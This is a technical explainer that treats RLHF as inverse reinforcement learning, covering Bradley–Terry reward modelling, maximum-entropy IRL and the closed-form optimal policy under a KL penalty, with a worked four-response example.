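# RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning, and the soft-Q form of the optimal policy

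## Reinforcement learning, its inverse, and training on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that the ones people pick tend to score higher, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT made RLHF widely known in 2022, and the method is still a common step in turning a text predictor into an assistant.

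In the first half of RLHF, people pick the better of two responses, and the developer fits a reward function that would account for their picks. The reward function gives a number to every response to every prompt, and these numbers come from the fitting procedure rather than from people scoring responses directly. Computer scientists have worked on much the same problem, inferring a reward function from observed choices, since the late 1990s under the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Roughly, the inferred reward function describes the people who did the picking, not the model, and it describes the model's eventual users only as far as they resemble those people. This account needs a good deal of qualification.

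### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning studies an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives numerical rewards. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

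Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit text generation into this model with the prompt "The color of the sky", which a language model continues with "is" and then "blue". The same sentence illustrates the basic terms here, with made-up probabilities and rewards. All logarithms are natural.

- The state, s, is the text so far: "The color of the sky is".
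- The action, a, is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary: "blue".
- The policy, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A language model is one: here, say, 0.9 for "blue" and 0.1 for "grey".
- The reward, r(s,a), is the number that an action earns in a state: 0 for "is", 1 for "blue".
- The return is the total reward over a whole response: 0 + 1 = 1 for "is blue".
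- The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out its choices are: 0.325 for the 0.9/0.1 split, and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for an even one.
- The KL divergence of a policy from a reference policy π_ref, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), measures how far the first departs from the second: 0.368 if the policy splits 0.9/0.1 where the reference splits evenly.

When the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over n tokens, the KL divergence from it is log n minus the policy's entropy (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 in the example above), so penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.511. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under the reference, so a KL penalty confines training to text that the reference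 model could have produced, however rarely.

Text generation is a simple environment because its dynamics are known in advance. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines a token-level decision process in which the state is all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with the new token appended. The process stops at a special end-of-sequence token, and the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. In a robotics task, by contrast, the learner usually has to discover by trial how the world responds, and Sun and van der Schaar list the dynamics of most such tasks as unknown.

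Appending tokens also means that the text only gets longer, so no state repeats within a response and each state has exactly one history. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root, a branch for every token at every step, and a finished response at each leaf. This requires the state to keep the whole text, because different histories could lead to the same state if it kept only the most recent tokens. The tree is far too large to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500 responses of 100 tokens each. But it has no loops or merging paths, which makes the algebra of later results much simpler than it would be for a robot or a video game.

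The tree has no reward. Appending "blue" doesn't produce a number, so someone has to supply one, and in RLHF it normally comes only once, as a score for the whole finished response. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that implementations also usually set the discount factor to 1, which means no discounting. One effect, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, is that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300.

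With a single reward at the end, it is tempting to drop the tree and treat the whole response as one action. Reinforcement learning has a name for a problem in which the agent acts once, collects a reward and stops: a bandit. Both descriptions are in use, sometimes in the same system. Rafailov and colleagues call it "an interesting contradiction" that developers fit the reward as if for a bandit and then run the optimisation token by token. It is less of a contradiction than it looks, at least for the quantity that training maximises, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

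log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the sum runs over the tokens of y. Any quantity built from rewards and log-probabilities of whole responses can be split into per-token terms that sum to the same value. The bandit description doesn't show how much each token contributed to the verdict.

### The RLHF pipeline

Before anyone applied the method to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can neither demonstrate nor easily write a reward for, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare. A neural network fitted a reward to the answers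 while the agent trained on the current version of that reward. Judging a pair took three to five seconds. The backflip needed about an hour of human time, and across the tasks people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to general instruction-following. Its method for training InstructGPT set the order of steps that textbooks still give.

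1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers write example responses, and the developer trains the pretrained model, GPT-3 in this case, to predict their tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. The fine-tuned model generates several responses to a prompt and a labeler ranks them. Labelers ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. There were 33,000 prompts at this stage.
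3. Reward model. A network takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x,y). Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice.
4. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generates responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

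Ouyang and colleagues count these as three steps, treating the comparisons and the reward model as one. The resulting model, InstructGPT, worked well enough to change the field. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

The last step has a compact statement, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give in the form now standard. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

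J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

where the prompts x come from the training set, the response y comes from π itself, and π_ref is normally the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it go wherever the score is high.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. It saw a limited set of responses during its own training, and a policy under heavy pressure to score well can wander into text where the scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty, at every token, to reduce this over-optimisation. By the product rule above, the per-token version is the same objective:

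J(π) = E[Σ_t (r(s_t,a_t) − β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)))]

with r equal to zero until the last token. Some papers arrange the terms differently. Rafailov and colleagues, for one, move β log π_ref into the reward and give the policy a bonus of β times its entropy, which comes to the same total but changes what "reward" refers to. Readers who compare formulas across papers should check for this first.

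The version of InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues preferred was trained to optimise J(π) plus a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text. They added this term because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks. The results that support reading RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning concern J(π) without it.

Lambert describes post-training recipes up to 2026 in which preference training is one stage among many. The open Tülu 3 recipe, for example, starts with about a million instruction examples, continues with about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. This last stage rewards correct answers, for example to mathematics problems, without using human preferences. Leading models now go through many rounds of such training, often with specialised models merged at the end. An account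 of RLHF as inference about people covers only the parts of a recipe whose reward comes from people's choices, which may be a modest share of a current model's training.

### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from observed behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. They wanted to use this to learn skills from people who have them and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are pursuing.

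In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, the learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward, along with either the expert's policy or a set of recorded trajectories, and must find the reward that best explains them. Their running example is a driver merging onto a busy motorway who wants to know how the driver alongside trades speed against safety. The usual reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour directly is that a reward is more likely than a policy to remain useful when the environment changes. For example, a preference for avoiding collisions still applies on a wet road, where a copied steering habit may be useless.

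The inverse problem, as stated, has too many solutions. If the reward is zero for every action in every state, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the learner observed. Many nonzero rewards can also fit the same behavior. If an expert always completes "The color of the sky is" with "blue", then a reward of 1 for "blue" and 0 for everything else fits. The reward still fits if the 1 is raised to 100, or if the other colours are ranked in any order below "blue".

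More data does not resolve the ambiguity, because even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point to Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell responded with a method that considers the rewards that make the observed policy optimal and prefers one that makes it better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. The heuristic is sensible, but it is the researcher's choice and does not follow from the evidence.

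Human comparisons avoid the zero-reward problem in a different way. Under the formula in the reward-model step, a reward of zero everywhere predicts that labelers will split evenly on every pair. If nine labelers in ten prefer one response to another, the data count against the zero reward. The KL penalty does something similar in training. When the reward is zero, J(π) contains only the penalty, and the reference is the only policy that avoids it entirely, so behaviour that differs from the reference needs some reward to explain it. Both methods replace the assumption that the chosen option is the best with a rule for how often each option should be chosen. Comparisons still don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between responses, and hence the predictions, unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore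 had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Whether RLHF is inverse reinforcement learning depends partly on how strictly one uses the term. Christiano and colleagues contrast their method with IRL from demonstrations, but they also describe it as a specific instance of cooperative IRL, in which a human and a robot act together to maximise the human's reward. Sun and van der Schaar review all of language-model alignment as IRL but give preference-based methods a separate row in their table of problem settings. Broadly defined, IRL means inferring a reward from the choices or behaviour it is supposed to guide, and fitting a reward model to comparisons meets that definition. RLHF still differs from the 2000 formulation of IRL because the labeler does not write the response or move through the tree token by token, and judges only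 finished texts that a model generated.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The labelers were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI and selected with a screening test. Any two of them agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' comparisons predicted the other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in the training data. This suggests that the fitted reward captured preferences the contractors shared, not just individual quirks. The result gives little evidence about the preferences of people outside the hiring pool. The labelers were also not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those users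 wanted.

The labelers' instructions matter as well. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying that these were what they really cared about. Presumably the same 40 people would have made different picks, and so produced a different fitted reward, if they had followed the second set of instructions from the start. The reward in step 3 is best read as describing how these people did this job under the instructions they were given.

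A second inference concerns the model. After training, one can observe the language model's probabilities and infer the reward for which they would be optimal. This inference is practical because the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a closed form, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on it to avoid training a separate reward model. The reward inferred this way describes the trained policy, whereas the reward fitted to labelers' choices is evidence about the labelers. The two may differ because the policy may have fallen short of its target or learned something else during training.

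### A four-response example

An example small enough to work by hand illustrates all of this. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The policy therefore chooses a token in three states (the bare prompt, the prompt followed by A, and the prompt followed by B), and there are four finished responses. The uniform reference policy picks each token with probability 1/2, so it produces each response with probability 1/4. The penalty coefficient β is 1. The reward arrives with the second token and is easiest to specify through its exponential, because the model of choice and the optimal policy both use it in that form.

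| Response | exp(r) | r | Probability under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 9 | 2.197 | 1/4 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| BA | 4 | 1.386 | 1/4 |
| BB | 2 | 0.693 | 1/4 |

The best and the worst response both begin with A, so whether A is a good first token depends on what the policy does next. The reward for the first token is zero whichever token is chosen, so it can't be used to judge that choice.

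Three policies show how the objective trades reward against the KL penalty. The reference policy's expected reward is the average of the four rewards, 1.069, and its penalty is zero, so it scores 1.069. A policy that always answers AA has the highest possible expected reward, 2.197. But the reference gives AA only a quarter of the time, so the penalty is log 4 ≈ 1.386 and the policy scores 0.811, which is worse than not training at all. A policy that chooses the first token by a coin toss and then always chooses A produces AA and BA half the time each. Its expected reward is 1.792 and its penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.693, so it scores 1.099, slightly more than the reference.

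## Comparisons and demonstrations as noisy choices

Inferring a reward from people's choices requires a formula for the probability of each choice under a given reward. RLHF has such a formula for choices between two responses. IRL traditionally works from demonstrations, and one of its best-known versions has a formula for those. Both formulas apply the same rule to different sets of options. Reward modelling is IRL in exactly this sense, which is narrower than the label suggests.

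### Pairs and rankings

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₀:

P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₀))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))

The log-odds of the preference therefore equal the difference in reward. In the four-response example, exp(r) is 9 for AA and 4 for BA, so a labeler picks AA over BA with probability 9/13, or about 69%. The labeler picks AA over AB 90% of the time. The formula also works for fragments of a trajectory, such as the short video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) states it for fragments.

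The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a ranking of K responses. The labeler picks a favourite from all K, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks a favourite from the remaining K − 1 in the same way, and so on. The ranking AA, BA, BB, AB has probability 9/16 × 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.21. It is the most likely of the 24 possible rankings, but labelers would still produce a different one almost 80% of the time.

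InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and applied Bradley–Terry to every pair instead of fitting this model directly. The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If AA ranks above BA and BA above BB, then AA must rank above BB, but splitting counts this as a third observation. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the right reward when Plackett–Luce holds, and that the full-ranking method has the smaller variance in large samples. In the paper's simulations, the gap was wider for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

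### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real demonstrations contain detours and errors, and methods that assume an optimal demonstrator work poorly on them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) drops that assumption and gives every trajectory a probability, good or bad. The paper describes a trajectory τ by its feature totals f(τ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumes that its return is a weighted sum, θ·f(τ). Among the many distributions over trajectories whose average features match the average in the demonstrations, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support.

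The exponential form follows in one step. Maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) with a multiplier θ_i for each feature that has to match, and a multiplier μ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0, so p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(θ·f(τ′))

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and the demonstrator picks a whole trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return). In the four-response example the exponentials add up to 16, so a demonstrator writes AA nine times in 16, BA four times, BB twice and AB once. This form assumes that each action has a certain result, as appending a token does; random transitions need a different treatment.

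Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 72.4% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route and 77.3% for another IRL model, in which the driver makes a separate noisy choice at each junction.

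The path-level model's lead over the junction-level model is small, but the difference between the two matters for language models, which also choose one step at a time. In the junction-level model, the probability of a turn depends on the best route that follows it. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. The path-level model gives each route a probability of 1/3, while the junction-level model gives 1/2 to the route that splits off alone and 1/4 to each of the others. Similarly, in the four-response example, the best response beginning with A has an exponential of 9 and the best beginning with B has 4, so the junction-level model starts with A 9/13 of the time, while the path-level model does so 10/16 of the time.

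The two models agree if the value of a first token is summed over everything that can follow it, which gives 9 + 1 = 10 after A and 4 + 2 = 6 after B. Ziebart and colleagues compute these sums by working backwards from the ends of the paths. With weights from the reference policy, the same sums give the soft values that determine the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

### One rule, two sets of options

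Zhu and colleagues write both models in the same notation. For any set of options C, the probability of choosing τ is

P(τ | C) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ_τ′∈C exp(θ·f(τ′))

In a comparison C contains two trajectories, and in a demonstration it contains all of them.

| | Comparison of AA with BA | Demonstration of AA |
|---|---|---|
| Options | AA, BA | AA, AB, BA, BB |
| Denominator | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 16 |
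| Probability of AA | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 9/16 ≈ 0.56 |
| Source of the option set | The developer shows it to the person | The learner assumes it |

One derivation covers both gradients. The log-probability of the choice is θ·f(τ) minus the log of the denominator. Differentiating the log of the denominator gives the features of every option, each weighted by that option's probability. Hence

∇ log P(τ | C) = f(τ) − Σ_τ′∈C P(τ′ | C) f(τ′)

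The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward weights is the features of the chosen option minus the expected features under the model. For a comparison in which τ₁ was chosen over τ₀ and had probability p under the model, the gradient simplifies to (1 − p)(f(τ₁) − f(τ₀)). For the same feature difference, a less probable choice therefore changes the weights more.

Suppose each of the four responses has its own feature, so that θ is the list of their rewards, and every reward starts at zero. Choosing AA over BA pushes AA's reward up by 1/2 and BA's down by 1/2, and leaves the other two unchanged. A demonstration of AA pushes its reward up by 3/4 and each of the others down by 1/4. Once the rewards are correct, the pushes cancel on average. For example, a demonstration pushes AA's reward up by 7/16 when the demonstrator writes AA, which happens 9 times in 16, and down by 9/16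 the other 7 times.

When the reward model is a neural network, the gradient of r with respect to the network's parameters replaces f, and the formula is otherwise unchanged. The theorems of Zhu and colleagues apply only when the features are fixed, as they are when the developer trains only the network's last layer.

### What a long list of options costs

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the fitted weights for both kinds of data. Leaving out a regularisation term, the bounds have the form

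- comparisons: error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))
- demonstrations: error ≤ C √(N²(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of observations, d the number of features, δ the probability that the bound fails, and C a constant. N is the largest number of trajectories that can start from any one state. The factor γ gets exponentially smaller as the range of possible returns widens, because a labeler who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how much the two returns differ.

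The error bound for demonstrations thus grows in proportion to N, so keeping it constant takes N² times as much data, or 16 times as many demonstrations when there are four responses. With the 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, the bound is too loose to be useful at any realistic sample size. Comparisons avoid the factor of N because each one adds a single feature difference to the gradient. A demonstration adds differences between the chosen trajectory and every alternative, and the proof bounds the resulting noise by a term that grows with the number of pairs of trajectories.

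That bound is probably far too pessimistic about demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve it. Their bound for full rankings also has a factor of K⁴ that their bound for split rankings doesn't. They attribute this to a loose analysis, since the full-ranking method is the more efficient of the two.

A direct calculation supports the suspicion. When all rewards are equal, the Fisher information in one demonstration (the expected curvature of its log-likelihood) equals the covariance of the features across all N trajectories. For a comparison of two different trajectories picked at random, it equals that covariance times N/(2(N − 1)). One demonstration therefore provides between one and two times as much information as one comparison, however large the tree. At least in this case, the factor N comes from the proof rather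 than from the data.

A more solid reason to prefer comparisons is that they take less computation. The gradient for a demonstration needs an average over every possible trajectory. The backward sums of Ziebart and colleagues compute this efficiently on a road map, because many routes share the same segments. In a tree of text no two paths merge, so there are at least as many states as responses and the recursion saves almost no computation. The learner therefore has to approximate the denominator of a demonstration's probability, for example by sampling, whereas the denominator for a comparison has only two terms and can be computed directly.

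A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee a good policy either, because the bounds measure error only in directions that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however large the number of comparisons n. With a pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered actions, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. They see this as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty.

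### Other feedback as choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and many other kinds of human behaviour towards a robot as choices from a set of options. The model requires the set of options the person could have chosen and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot would do. The probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(α r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When an option stands for several possible trajectories, the model uses their average reward.

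| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected of it |
| Instruction in words | All relevant instructions | Any trajectory that fits the words |

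The scheme is most useful where the options are not obvious. A robot that never moves would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water." But someone who wanted the robot to stay still could have told it to, and the model accounts for that unused instruction.

Jeon and colleagues note that an implicit option set lets people choose from far more options than anyone could show them, but the learner may have the set wrong. They also tested demonstrations and comparisons in simulation, on grid maps where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustment. The simulated people made no random errors in these runs, so the result provides little evidence about noisy labelers. InstructGPT also used demonstrations first and comparisons second, but its demonstrations trained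 the policy and only the comparisons trained the reward model.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule much as Ziebart and colleagues do. They consider a person who settles for "good enough", so that their average reward falls ε short of the best option's. Boltzmann choice has the highest entropy of all the ways of choosing with that shortfall, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller α. A labeler who picks AA over BA nine times in 13, when the rewards differ by 0.811, has a shortfall of 4/13 × 0.811 ≈ 0.25. The derivation shows that the rule is a cautious guess when only the shortfall is known, but whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

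### The judge and the policy

In reward modelling, the agent is the labeler, whose actions are choices between responses. One could infer the reward from these choices without ever using it to train a language model.

In that inference, the grounding function maps a labeler's pick to the response itself, which assumes that labelers care which response the user gets. But they are paid whichever response they pick. A labeler in a hurry might favour responses that are quick to check, and the fitted reward would then be higher for such responses, for reasons that have more to do with the labeler's job than with quality.

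The second inference treats the trained policy as the agent. The policy that maximises J(π) gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), so one can infer a reward from its probabilities, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. This requires the two models but no human data. Suppose training stops early in the four-response example, when the policy produces AA 40% of the time and BA 25%. The reference policy gives both responses the same probability, so the inferred reward gap is log(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47, while the labelers' picks imply a gap of log(9/4) ≈ 0.81.

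The literature often switches between the two inferences without comment. Sun and van der Schaar class both RLHF and DPO as IRL because both infer preferences from human feedback, which is an inference about the judge, but their derivation of DPO expresses the reward through the optimal policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the reward model from the formula for the optimal policy and recovers Bradley–Terry when the reference policy is uniform. If a labeler chose between two responses by sampling from the optimal policy restricted to that pair, the odds of choosing y₁ over y₀ would be π_ref(y₁|x) exp(r(x,y₁)/β) to π_ref(y₀|x) exp(r(x,y₀)/β). The reference terms cancel if the reference policy is uniform. Otherwise, labelers would have to favour text that is probable under the reference policy, and nothing about their task suggests that they do.

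### Human noise and the KL coefficient

The same two formulas contain two coefficients that are easy to confuse. The labeler's exponent is αr, where α is large for people who choose consistently and zero for people who choose at random. The policy's exponent is r/β, where β is the KL coefficient. Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Jeon and colleagues write β for the labeler's coefficient, while *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses α. In Sun and van der Schaar's account of DPO, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reward by β, which would put 1/β in the loss, but the loss they print has β.

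The developer sets β but can only estimate or assume a value for α, which describes the labelers. α can't be identified separately from comparisons, because doubling α and halving every reward leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could include a noise parameter and then set it to 1, and the usual reward-model loss also fixes it at 1. The fitted reward is therefore αr, and the trained policy depends on the ratio α/β.

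Suppose the labelers in the example had the same values but chose more carefully, with α = 2 instead of 1. They would pick AA over BA with odds of 81 to 16. The fitted exponentials would be 81, 1, 16 and 4, and at β = 1 the best policy would produce AA 79% of the time instead of 56%. Doubling β would restore the original policy exactly. So a developer who switches to a more careful team with the same values and leaves β alone gets a policy further from the reference.

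A single β cannot correct for noise that varies across topics. If labelers are reliable on cooking questions but close to guessing on tax law, the fitted rewards for tax answers will be close together, and the policy will stay nearer to the reference policy on tax questions. That caution may be sensible, but it is an unintended effect of the labelers' uncertainty.

### Whether this is inverse reinforcement learning

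*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives a formal argument for calling RLHF inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL models a preference for one action over all the others, while RLHF models a preference for one action in a pair over the other. If only two actions exist, the two problems are the same, and a comparison is equivalent to a demonstration.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense" because its aim is not to rationalise observed behaviour. The developer learns a reward from human judgements and then solves the resulting decision problem. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise separates the two, classifying IRL as learning from demonstrations and RLHF as learning from preferences.

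The objection that RLHF and IRL have different aims seems weak. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model does rationalise behaviour, because it finds the reward under which the labelers' choices were most probable. The developer then uses that reward, but this doesn't set RLHF apart from IRL. Ng and Russell already wanted IRL partly as a way to learn skills from experts, and Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes.

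A better objection is that the judge isn't acting in the environment whose reward is in question. A taxi driver's route is evidence because the driver could have taken other roads and faced the consequences of the choice, and the learner needs a map of the roads to interpret it. A labeler only compares finished texts, so neither the tree of tokens nor planning enters the likelihood. Reward modelling is IRL only for a one-step decision problem with two options, a case so simple that "estimating a choice model" describes it just as well. IRL results on inferring rewards from sequences of actions don't automatically carry over.

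The difference also matters in practice, where it often favours comparisons. Suppose the people writing demonstrations in the four-response example cannot produce AA, perhaps because it is a proof beyond their ability. They write BA, BB and AB in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Maximum-entropy IRL then pushes the reward of AA towards minus infinity, because it assumes that they could have written any response. Jeon and colleagues warn about this danger of using the wrong option set. Comparisons need only a model that sometimes generates AA and a labeler who can recognise that it is better. Sun and van der Schaar give as a main reason for using preference data that people are often better at choosing between responses than at writing them, so a policy trained on a learned reward can outperform its demonstrators. However, comparisons provide no direct evidence about responses that labelers never saw,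 and the reward for those responses depends on how the network generalises.

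## The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Once the developer has a reward, the goal of RLHF is to find the policy that maximises J(π), the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This problem has an exact closed-form solution, which can be written in terms of the probability of a whole response or the probability of each token.

### Whole responses

Take a single prompt x and treat the whole response y as one action. A policy's score on this prompt is

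J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) (r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

Writing r as β log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the weights π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) added up to 1. They usually don't, so call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

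Now π* is a proper policy. Substituting Z(x)π*(y|x) for the weights gives

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the only optimal policy, and its score is β log Z(x). If the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, the same argument applies to the average over prompts. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, and this argument does not show that training will reach π*.

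The identity also shows that the score of any policy π falls below the best score by β times the average KL divergence of π from π*. Tan and Hong (2025) state this result in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. In the four-response example, Z is (9 + 1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 4, so the best possible score is log 4 ≈ 1.386. The reference policy scored 1.069, always answering AA scored 0.811, and tossing a coin and then choosing A scored 1.099. Their KL divergences from π* are 0.317, 0.575 and 0.288, which equal their shortfalls from the best score. The optimal policy produces AA, AB, BA and BB with probabilities 9/16, 1/16, 4/16 and 2/16. Its expected reward is 1.669 and its penalty is 0.283.

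Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's own responses. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₀|x) = (π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))/β)

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the odds they had under the reference policy. A reward advantage of 0.69β doubles the odds. A response that the reference produces a million times less often than another needs 13.8β more reward to become equally likely, and a response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula also amplifies errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds of that response rise by a factor of about 148.

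### What β does to the optimum

Changing β in the four-response example moves the optimal policy between two extremes.

| β | AA | AB | BA | BB | Best score, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.069 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.191 | 1.234 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.010 | 0.157 | 0.039 | 1.619 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.197 |

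With a very large β, the policy stays close to the reference, and the best score is close to the reference's average reward. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the term "distribution collapse" for the second extreme. They cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue, where models trained on reward alone wrote less fluent and less varied text. They also point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response, a policy without the penalty would still give only its top-scoring answer. That might be acceptable for a request with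 one right answer, but a model that answers every request for a poem with the same poem has lost variety, which the reward does not measure.

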